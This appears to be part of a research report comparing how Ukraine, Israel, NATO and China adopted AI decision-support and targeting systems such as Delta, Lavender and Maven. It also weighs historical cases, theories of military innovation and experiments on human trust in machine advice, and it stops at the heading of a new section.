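Delta gathers reports of enemy forces from drones, satellites, cameras and soldiers, and puts them on a map that troops can open on a phone. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces Delta to Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group whose engineers began work in 2016 to help soldiers fighting in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, describes it as a top-down programme that began under NATO sponsorship. The CSIS account is probably right, because it is more detailed and draws on conversations with the developers. Delta's origin matters because CSIS presents the system as a bottom-up model for the Pentagon to learn from.

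| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Volunteers start work on a digital map |
| 2022 | Ukrainian forces use Delta in the defence of Kyiv; developers release more than 30 updates in the year |
| 2023 | The defence ministry's software centre takes over the system |
| 2024 | Developers add Vezha, which streams and analyses drone video; by September an AI tool, Avengers, is detecting enemy equipment |
| August 2024 | Official adoption by the army, national guard, border guards and police |
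| August 2025 | The defence minister orders its use at every level |

Two months after the 2025 order, the number of units using Delta had risen by nearly 10 per cent, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*. Some units had therefore not been using it a year after its official adoption, although Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units* had reported the 2024 decision as covering all of them.

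The ministry also reported that the average monthly number of new users had risen by 30 per cent, but gave no total. The figure of 100,000 users in CSIS's paper is a goal. Activity figures are better evidence of regular use. Around the end of 2024, soldiers were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects on the map each month, and drone crews were using Delta to plan about 106,000 missions a month so that they did not jam one another.

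Official figures for targets are harder to interpret. In August 2025 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* said Delta supported attacks on more than 2,000 targets a day. In October the minister, Denys Shmyhal, gave a total of 130,000 verified targets since the system's launch, according to UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network*. Reaching that total at 2,000 a day would take 65 days, so by "launch" he probably meant the August order. In June 2026 soldiers recorded more than 6,600 drone hits a day in Delta, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026), but Delta did not necessarily make those hits possible. The ministry also wants allies to help pay for the system, which gives it a reason to publish large numbers.

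The AI in Delta is used mostly for detection. Avengers searches thousands of video streams at once and was detecting about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in September 2024. According to CSIS, developers were then still working on software to coordinate a whole attack, from the first sighting to the damage assessment, and on a Ukrainian-language chatbot for technical support. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence AI chief predicted that the advantage would go to the system that understands its data better and "proposes solutions" (Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). Some of this work may already happen outside Delta. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) cites a 2024 report that Ukrainian forces were using Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations.

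Some units now rely on parts of Delta. A few have organised all their communication around its messaging service, although technical problems have kept others from using it. Soldiers also have an alternative map, Kropyva, which first became popular with the artillery. Delta keeps its data on servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles, but units need an internet connection to access it. At the front, they usually connect through Starlink, an American satellite service.

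### How Gospel and Lavender produce targets

Israel's best-known systems come from Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit. A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald carried about 14 months into the Gaza war, found that the unit had been experimenting with data science since about 2014. Its leaders considered hiring Palantir but decided to build their own software.

Gospel runs hundreds of algorithms over intercepted messages, satellite images and social media to produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets. One algorithm searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging when they buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer enters the approved ones in a "target bank".

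Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that analysts once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day. That is a 730-fold increase, but Kohavi had championed the software, and his comparison leaves out how thoroughly analysts checked each target.

Lavender identifies people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) revealed the system, based on accounts from six anonymous intelligence officers. They said Lavender learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they match. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones raises a person's score.

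Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target. A lower threshold produces more names, but the evidence against the added people is weaker. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. Other software alerted officers when a marked person came home, and the air force could then bomb the house.

### How officers checked the targets

Before the war, Israeli analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, including junior members it had not routinely tracked.

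About two weeks into the war, according to +972's sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people that Lavender had marked. They found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could not identify men whom Lavender had marked by mistake.

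If the 90 per cent figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such affiliation. The real number could be higher because officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had used data on civil defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives, which would have made the system more likely to select civilians.

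The army rejected this account in a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and said its directives required analysts to verify every target independently.

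Part of the disagreement may come from a difference between rules and practice, since the directives could have required a check that officers under pressure skipped. The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is much less convincing. In a 2023 lecture, which +972 obtained on video, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants.

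The Post's later investigation supports much of the officers' account. Three people described Lavender's scores, and two said the army had cut the number of human sources required to confirm a prediction from two to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops had sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. But the Post found that vetting took between three minutes and five hours, so 20 seconds was not the general rule. Most of its sources were anonymous, and some may have been the same people who spoke to +972. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

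The checks seem to have been short partly because commanders wanted targets quickly, and not only because the list was long. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each worked 12 hours a day, they could have spent an hour on every one of the 37,000 names in about ten days. This estimate is optimistic, since they also had Gospel's targets to check. One officer recalled superiors shouting for more targets.

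Commanders also made the decisions that most affected how many civilians died. According to +972's sources, they chose to bomb junior militants at home and allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each militant. Lavender supplied enough names for them to apply those rules to thousands of people.

The reasons given for ending the mass bombing of junior militants did not concern Lavender's accuracy. One officer said the bombing stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others mentioned American pressure and that most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed.

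By October 2023, Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. About 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Yet an internal audit found that some of its language software misunderstood Arabic slang. Hamas members often said "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell which they meant. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm.

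Two former senior commanders told the Post that this focus on technology was a significant reason the 7 October attack surprised Israel. An analyst who had found Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. Officers have reasons to blame others after such a failure, and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, declined to comment. Still, the staff cuts are evidence that the unit had given up part of its older method.

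### NATO's version of Maven

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase of Maven from Palantir on 25 March 2025, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The software was for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system* quotes NATO as saying that the purchase took only six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, and was one of the fastest in its history.

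NATO bought Maven without considering competing bids, more than four years after the US Army first tested it. NATO could also follow the example of US European Command, which was moving its own staff work onto Maven and is led by the same American general who heads NATO's Allied Command Operations. Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), who all worked at European Command, report in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* that 10 of the 11 American combatant commands had the software by that April.

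NATO expected to start using Maven in May 2025, about eight months after it set out the requirement. That August, its exercise centre in Norway was still training selected staff, according to *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). After NATO had installed the software at its military headquarters in Belgium and at a second headquarters in the Netherlands, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". His remark suggests that staff at those headquarters did not yet depend on it.

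It is unclear which NATO members have adopted Maven themselves. According to Rozouvan, in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, a NATO representative said at the time of the purchase that Maven was already active in nine member countries. The Insider reports that the British army uses Palantir's technology and that the Norwegian and Danish armed forces have tested it. But Palantir sells several products, so the technology may not be Maven, and the article The Insider cites for Norway is about the customs service.

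NATO officials told Kreps that each member country decides how confident an AI system must be before anyone acts on its output. Two allies could therefore receive the same detection, and only one might treat it as a target.

Some NATO members may prefer Ukraine's Delta. Safronov (2026) reports in *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System* that Germany's army tested it in drone exercises, and Ukraine announced on 24 November 2026 that Germany had signed a letter of intent to use Delta and help develop it. *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) notes that Germany will not see Ukrainian combat data and that the practical terms still need a separate agreement. Delta's chief technology officer told Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, that the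 first foreign partner would get access in 2027. The officer expected early users to test the system rather than rely on it.

Delta's developers plan to share its source code, which may appeal to governments that want to depend less on American suppliers. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that European unease about the use of AI in the Iran war could strengthen that wish.

### What China's army has asked for

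*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. Each request describes a product and invites companies to bid. One was for software to predict the course of international events from news and social media, and another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the targeting requests were about finding, identifying and tracking objects, especially ships and submarines, and a few were about assessing damage after a strike.

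China's army sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. But Hawkins and Kott expected inexperienced officers to accept a machine's advice more readily than experienced ones, so the officers who most need the software may be the least able to notice its mistakes. Procurement documents do not show whether Chinese officers would trust it.

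A request also does not show that the technology is in use, since a company still has to win a contract, deliver a working product, and persuade a headquarters to adopt it. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. An earlier study by CSET found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, or about 0.5 per cent. The two totals cannot be compared to measure growth, because one counts contracts and the other counts requests.

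Commercial firms win some of this work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 764 contracts for companies without a traditional role in defence, but concludes that state-owned firms still lead. Army documents also include requests for products built on commercial language models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system that would use a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

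Evidence that China's army uses AI decision support is scarce, and how much it has deployed is a state secret. The Decoder reports that Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model an enemy's behaviour, which is training rather than command. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether companies had built all the products described in them, according to BusinessWorld.

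The procurement evidence is hard to check because the requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive. Their collection also excludes classified purchases, which probably include some of the most important command systems. They write for American policymakers and recommend countermeasures, so they have some reason to emphasise what China is attempting.

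### How far each has gone

| | Access | Regular use | Reliance | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine (Delta) | Ordered for all levels in 2025 | Well supported by activity figures, though these are official | In some units, for some functions | No evidence |
| Israel (Gospel and Lavender) | By 2021 | Yes; the army has publicised Gospel | Reported for late 2023; the army denies it | Not formally |
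| NATO (Maven) | From 2025 | Training and early use | No evidence | No evidence |
| China | Requests and some contracts | Reported in simulations | Unknown | Unknown |

The Israeli case is the hardest to classify. An officer had to approve each strike on a target Lavender identified, so the army had not delegated the decision to attack. But where officers checked only that a target was male, they in effect let the software decide which men were militants. Hawley made a similar point about poorly trained Patriot crews.

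The American pace falls within the range of the others. Maven took about two years from its first test to become central to one corps, and under six to reach most combatant commands. Delta took eight years from the start of development to official adoption. Lavender, which the Post dates to 2020, took about three years to reach the level of reliance that officers described, after at least six years of work on data.

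War seems to best explain why some militaries adopted decision support more deeply than others. Ukraine's volunteers began building their system during the fighting in the Donbas, and it grew quickly after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Israel built its software mostly between wars, but reportedly loosened its checks within two weeks of the 7 October attack. NATO, which was at peace, bought its system quickly and was still learning how to use it.

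The size of a force is a poor guide to how far it has adopted AI decision support. Ukraine's army is larger than those of nearly all NATO members and has gone further than most of them, but China's is much larger than Israel's and has no visible lead. Central political control is also a poor guide. China has the most of it, and in Ukraine, Delta spread for years before a minister ordered everyone to use it. In Israel, Sariel's authority over a single unit seems to have mattered more than any government order.

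Commercial software made NATO's quick purchase possible, and Ukraine could not run Delta as it does without foreign servers and Starlink. But Israel decided against buying from Palantir and apparently used AI most extensively, so access to such products better explains how quickly militaries adopt decision support than how extensively they use it.

War also makes adoption easier to see. Ukraine publishes figures partly to win support from its allies, and Israeli officers spoke to journalists because of what they had seen in Gaza. China has had no comparable war to make such evidence public, so secrecy may explain some of its apparent lag.

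## What explains the differences in speed and depth

The table below collects the dates from all the cases. "Unclear" means that no firm date is public or that nobody set how many units were meant to have the system.

| Case | Working demonstration | First operational use | Use by most intended units | Deepest stage reached | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British radar and fighter control | 1935 | 1937 | 1939 | Reliance | Known threat |
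| SAGE | 1950 | 1958 | 1960 | Reliance; delegation of steering only | Known threat |
| NTDS | 1959 | 1962 | After 1966 | Reliance | Known threat, then war |
| WWMCCS | Unclear | 1960s | Unclear | Reliance | Known threat |
| Aegis | 1974 | 1983 | About 1989, counting cruisers only | Delegation, where captains allow it | Known threat |
| Patriot | Unclear | 1984 | Unclear | Delegation, from 1991 | Known threat, then war |
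| FRESH | By 1986 | 1986 | Built for one headquarters | Limited regular use | Sponsor |
| DART | 1990 | Winter of 1990 to 1991 | Unclear | Regular use | War |
| Blue Force Tracker | 1997 (earlier version) | By early 2003 | Later in the 2000s | Regular use | War |
| Command Post of the Future | Unclear | 2004 | Unclear | Regular use | Sponsor, then war |
| Future Combat Systems | Parts only | Never | Never | None | Sponsor |
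| Deep Green | Parts at most | Never | Never | None | Sponsor |
| CJADC2 | No single date | Parts only | No agreed end point | Varies by part | Sponsor |
| Maven Smart System | 2020 | By 2022 | 2025 | Regular use; some reliance reported | Sponsor, then war |
| Delta (Ukraine) | Work began in 2016 | By 2022 | By 2025 | Reliance in some units | War |
| Gospel and Lavender (Israel) | By 2020 | 2021 | Unclear | Reliance reported in 2023 | Sponsor, then war |
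| Maven at NATO | Bought ready-made | 2025 | Unclear | Early use | Sponsor |
| China's systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Sponsor |

The time from demonstration to first operational use ranges from under a year for DART to about nine years for Aegis. The systems adopted fastest were not the ones adopted most deeply. DART never got beyond regular use, while Aegis is one of only two systems in the table that may fire without a person's approval. The factors that explain speed may therefore not explain depth.

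### Threat, procedure and hardware

The explanation that an immediate threat speeds adoption fits DART best. American planners had to move an army to Saudi Arabia, and they were using the tool within months. But DARPA had proposed the project in May 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, so the crisis sped up work that was already planned. The threat explanation fits SAGE worst, because its first centre opened almost eight years after the first test, despite an urgent threat and almost unlimited money.

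The effect of threat on speed is hard to test because almost every successful system in the table was developed in response to a threat. FRESH and Deep Green, which came from a research agency without urgent demand from users, did badly. But research agencies also choose harder problems, so the difficulty of the task may explain the poor results just as well. Threat has a clearer effect on depth. Patriot crews first let the computer fire in combat when they were under Scud attack, and Israel reportedly loosened its checks on targets within two weeks of the 7 October 2023 attack.

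Britain adopted radar quickly partly because it fit well with existing procedure, and the RAF already had most of the reporting network. WWMCCS, by contrast, suited commanders poorly but stayed in use for three decades because they had no alternative.

A close fit with existing procedures may also limit what an army gains from a new tool. The US Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* argues that using generative AI only to speed up old procedures would waste its potential, and notes that armies first used the tank and the aeroplane in roles that made poor use of them. If that is right, the tools that enter service fastest may change command least. Maven is consistent with this so far, because it moves a target through the familiar steps of detection, checking and approval, only much faster.

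Whether a system needs new hardware affects how fast it spreads more than when it first enters service. Aegis had to wait for new ships, whereas Maven needed licences and network access, and it went from five American combatant commands in May 2024 to ten by the following April. British radar is an exception, because it needed tall masts and staffed stations along a whole coast but still reached most of its sites in four years. Finished software can be copied quickly, but writing it may take as long as building a ship. SAGE's master program, for example, was late.

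### Fallbacks, developers and disasters

NTDS was easier to accept because sceptical captains could keep their plotting boards as a fallback. A fallback is not essential, though, since Patriot crews had no other way to stop a Scud and delegated more to their computer than any NTDS captain did.

For depth, this explanation is partly circular, because a unit with a well-maintained fallback has by definition not reached reliance. Whether the older method still worked explains more of the reliance in the table than any of the six explanations considered here. The RAF over the sea in 1940, the Navy off Vietnam and the crews of Aegis ships came to rely on the machine because their older methods no longer worked. The main exception is Lavender. Israeli analysts could still examine the evidence behind each name, but according to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, the army stopped requiring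 them to do so.

Developers who worked beside the users helped Maven recover from a bad first test. FRESH had much the same advantage, but poor data still limited its use.

This kind of support may be harder to arrange for the language models inside newer systems. Defense One (2026) reports that the leading AI companies cannot give military users the in-depth support they need. Palantir's engineers may sit with the users, but they did not train Anthropic's model. Anthropic learned only afterwards that its tools had helped to plan the American raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026, and one company official worried most that nobody at the company had validated the model for compiling target lists. Similarly, in 1991 the office that maintained Patriot's software did not know how long crews were leaving their computers on.

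In the few cases available, a public disaster is more likely to change what a system may do than whether an armed force keeps it. In 2003, the Air Force took over the decision to fire Patriot within days of such a disaster. Aegis fits this pattern worst, because the loss of Iran Air 655 brought no new limits on automatic firing. The difference is reasonable, since Patriot's computer had mislabelled friendly aircraft, while Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. Neither disaster stopped purchases, and Central Command expanded its use of AI after the strike on the school at Minab.

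### Posen, Rosen and Horowitz

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He argued that military organisations protect their independence and routines, and seldom change much on their own. When a threat grows, civilian leaders step in and force a change, often with the help of an unconventional officer who has the expertise they lack. His theory predicts quick adoption where the danger is obvious and ministers push for it.

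In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argued that respected senior officers usually matter more to military innovation than civilians or mavericks do. In peacetime, he argued, such officers form a new idea of how to win and then create a promotion path for younger officers who practise it. One of his examples is the US Navy between the wars, where fliers gained a route to senior command without having to give up aviation. Change then takes about as long as the younger officers need to reach the top. Rosen would expect a tool that helps officers do their current jobs to spread quickly, and one that changes who commands to take a generation.

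Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), addresses differences between countries rather than services. It holds that how an innovation spreads depends on its cost and on how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so few countries have them. Technology with a commercial market costs each buyer less. Organisations find change easier if they spend on experiments, define their purpose broadly and have not had decades to form fixed habits. The theory implies that many armed forces will soon buy decision-support software, but far fewer will reorganise around it.

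The theories conflict most directly over British radar. Posen credits the civilians who made air defence a priority over the objections of an air force devoted to bombing, while Rosen credits RAF officers who had worked on air defence since the First World War. The dates support Rosen's account of both the control system and radar. The RAF had been improving the control system since 1918, and Dowding and the Air Ministry were funding radar by 1935, but the Cabinet did not decide to favour fighters over bombers until December 1937. That decision did help to provide the aircraft that made the system useful, so Posen is right that civilians contributed to its success.

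Later cases are similarly divided. Civilian orders often came after a system had spread. Ukraine's defence minister made Delta compulsory in 2025, after units had used it for years, and the Pentagon made Maven a program of record after every combatant command had it. When civilians set the pace for new projects in 2026, the Pentagon missed the first deadline. These cases count against a simple version of Posen's theory. But Robert Gates, a civilian, ended Future Combat Systems because it did not suit the war soldiers were fighting, which is the kind of intervention Posen describes.

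Rosen's theory fits Unit 8200, the Israeli unit that built Lavender, which brought in engineers and removed leaders it considered resistant to AI. Young officers there could see which skills led to promotion. The U.S. Army, by contrast, moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Yet it kept buying Patriot and delegated firing to it, so a weak career path did not prevent deep adoption, though it may have made that adoption more dangerous.

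Horowitz's theory gives the best account of NATO, which bought Maven in six months and was still learning to use it months later. It explains Future Combat Systems less well, because the Army had both the money and the will to reorganise. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer 2025) gives an older example. In the 1950s the Army replaced its regiments with five "Pentomic" battle groups per division, small enough to disperse on a nuclear battlefield. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the groups were too small for a long conventional fight. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had. Horowitz's theory assumes that the technology works, and willingness to change is an advantage only if it does.

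Some analysts think armed forces have the opposite fault and change too little. A RUSI paper on trust in AI argues that today's forces are structured much like the professional armies that followed the Napoleonic wars, and that too many people still do work machines could do better. The description is fair, but the cases show that a force can come to rely on a machine without reorganising. NTDS ships kept their captains, chain of command and combat information centers. Reorganisation seems necessary only for more ambitious changes, such as having units coordinate themselves from the bottom up.

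There are too few cases to settle the dispute. Even if each of the six explanations above were only yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table has 18 rows. Thirteen rows are American, and several systems shared engineers, sponsors or the same war. All three theories predict deep adoption in Israel after 7 October 2023, because the threat had risen and the unit had already promoted technologists and reorganised. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another. The same is true of explanations, since what helped a shipping schedule may not matter for a missile battery. The cases can rule out some simple claims, such as that a threat is enough to make adoption fast, but they cannot show how much weight each cause deserves.

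### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Unlike historical cases, experiments let researchers control conditions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

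Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it would have disagreed with them about half the time. They therefore changed their answer in a little under half of the disagreements. They did so most often for a fully trained human analyst, but preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn expected that a little knowledge of AI would make people overconfident in it, and the results fit that expectation. The estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These differences are modest, and the statistical models explain very little of the variation between people.

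Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, since it includes people who rightly accepted good advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who defers too much. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, hardly better than guessing, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice from a person or machine that might be able to.

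Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were under 26 and had been to university. This time they separated good advice from bad. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

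The cadets were also more sensitive to evidence about the adviser. They switched answers nearly twice as often when it had been extensively tested, and whether it was a human or a machine made almost no difference. The researchers think military education may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice pictures right, against 52 per cent for the public, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. They also took the test three years after the public did, when language models had become familiar.

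Cadets and the public had almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The measured rate of aversion is probably much too high. About 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received advice in about 520 rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice merely matched the cadet's answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

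### Experiments with serving officers

Serving officers have more experience than cadets, but they are harder to recruit. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of nearly 100 officers at the US Army War College, where Lushenko teaches, and the Naval War College. Each officer read nine invented profiles of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The profiles varied in nine features, such as precision and the number of civilians killed. Because the features varied at random, the more than 800 ratings show how much each one changes trust on average. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25.

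| Change in the technology described | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of the lowest | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
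| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Civilian deaths mattered almost three times as much as precision. It made no clear difference whether China or an ally already had the technology. This is surprising because officials often cite competition with China as a reason to move quickly.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions in the "war room", but the profiles described technologies on the ground, in the air or in space, used for tasks such as strikes and relaying communications. The results therefore provide little evidence about software that drafts a plan. The officers also rated a description and never had to accept or reject an actual recommendation. Their average trust was about 0.65 for several kinds of system, above the middle of the scale, so they were not hostile to AI. Lushenko acknowledges that the officers are not a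 representative sample of the American military.

In a separate survey at the same two colleges, Lushenko (2023, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*) compared officers' trust in AI with their support for adopting it. Trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in a comparison group when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5 per cent lower when a human supervised it. For battlefield decisions under machine oversight, officers supported adoption more than they trusted the technology. An officer may back a system because an enemy would otherwise be faster, or because superiors want it. This would help explain how officers can have access to a system well before they rely on it, as with the NTDS captains who had a computer aboard before they believed in it.

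Younger people may be less cautious. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that nearly 500 trainee officers at American universities, who took a version of the first survey, trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission. This seems to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets. However, the cadets' results are a better guide to behaviour, because they were answering questions they could get wrong, while the university trainees were stating an attitude.

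The experiments closest to real targeting come from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, tested a replica of an AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the study's three researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, above all when many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the team found no automation bias.

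This result conflicts with the common belief that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes, though Shereshevsky warns that it comes from a single study with clear limitations. The difference in approval rates doesn't show which source deserved more trust, so the participants may have been right to hesitate. People who know that researchers are watching may also take more care than a tired officer whose superior is demanding targets.

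That difference in conditions may explain much of the conflict with the reports about Lavender. Shereshevsky notes that a human team might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while a machine could produce fifty a day. An experiment with ten pictures or a few proposed strikes cannot show how carefully an officer reviews the fiftieth target of the day. An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, predicts that people who slow down a fast system will start to approve decisions in batches and defer too much to the machine. Researchers could test this by having officers review proposals for several hours, including a few bad ones.

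Realistic simulations suggest the opposite for single decisions. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that observed participants making moral choices about lethal force. Participants sometimes ignored the AI tool's data entirely, although most researchers assume people will give such data at least some weight.

### The crews of *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

The same preference for human sources appeared on *Vincennes* in 1988, when the captain's adviser on air threats trusted his colleagues over his screen. The Israeli participants were likewise more willing to act on advice from an analyst than from software, and the members of the public switched their answers most often when the advice came from a trained human.

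Kahn and colleagues go further and cite the incident as a case of algorithm aversion, claiming that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. This is inaccurate. Aegis supplied correct data, but it could not identify aircraft types and made no recommendation for the crew to reject.

Differences in training and available evidence may explain why the Patriot crews of 2003 accepted a false label and fired, which seems to contradict the experiments. The Army had drilled the crews to trust the system, whereas West Point teaches its cadets to ask how well a machine has been tested. If training can lower automation bias, it can presumably raise it as well. The crews also had much less evidence to check the label against. A cadet in an easier round could compare the picture with a guide and see that the AI was wrong, while the crew that shot down the Tornado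 had no working data link and about a minute to decide. Their error is therefore a doubtful example of automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn note that people distrust a system more after they have seen it fail, even if it is normally reliable. Consistent with this, the day after a battery shot down an American F/A-18, the battery's officers held fire because they no longer believed their screens. Within two days, the same people had trusted the system too much and then too little, or come close to doing so. An officer's trust in a machine may depend more on its most recent performance than on the officer's personality or knowledge of AI.

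None of the experiments covers the setting that made Patriot most dangerous, its automatic mode, in which an operator who hesitates has in effect agreed to fire. In each experiment, the machine gives advice and nothing happens until a person acts. The experiments also leave out errors of omission, which may have contributed to the strike at Minab. They therefore provide evidence about regular use of a system that makes recommendations, but little about delegation.

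These studies also measure individuals, while in most of the cases the organisation decided how far its members would depend on a machine, which left even a careful officer little chance to be careful. Kahn and colleagues observe that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote those procedures are at fault. The Army had put the Patriot crews in automatic mode, and Israeli officers approved Lavender's names quickly because their superiors had reportedly told them they could.

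## Forecasting AI in command roles from this record

A forecaster working from past cases picks a reference class, the set of cases that supplies a base rate, and then adjusts for how the new system differs. With so few cases, the choice of reference class largely determines the forecast. Seven of the systems described so far have reasonably firm dates for both a working demonstration and a first operational use: DART, British radar, Maven, NTDS, Blue Force Tracker, SAGE and Aegis. The gap between the two dates ranges from under a year to about nine years, with a median of three. Including Future Combat Systems and Deep Green, which never entered service, doubles the median to six years.

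### How accurate earlier forecasts were

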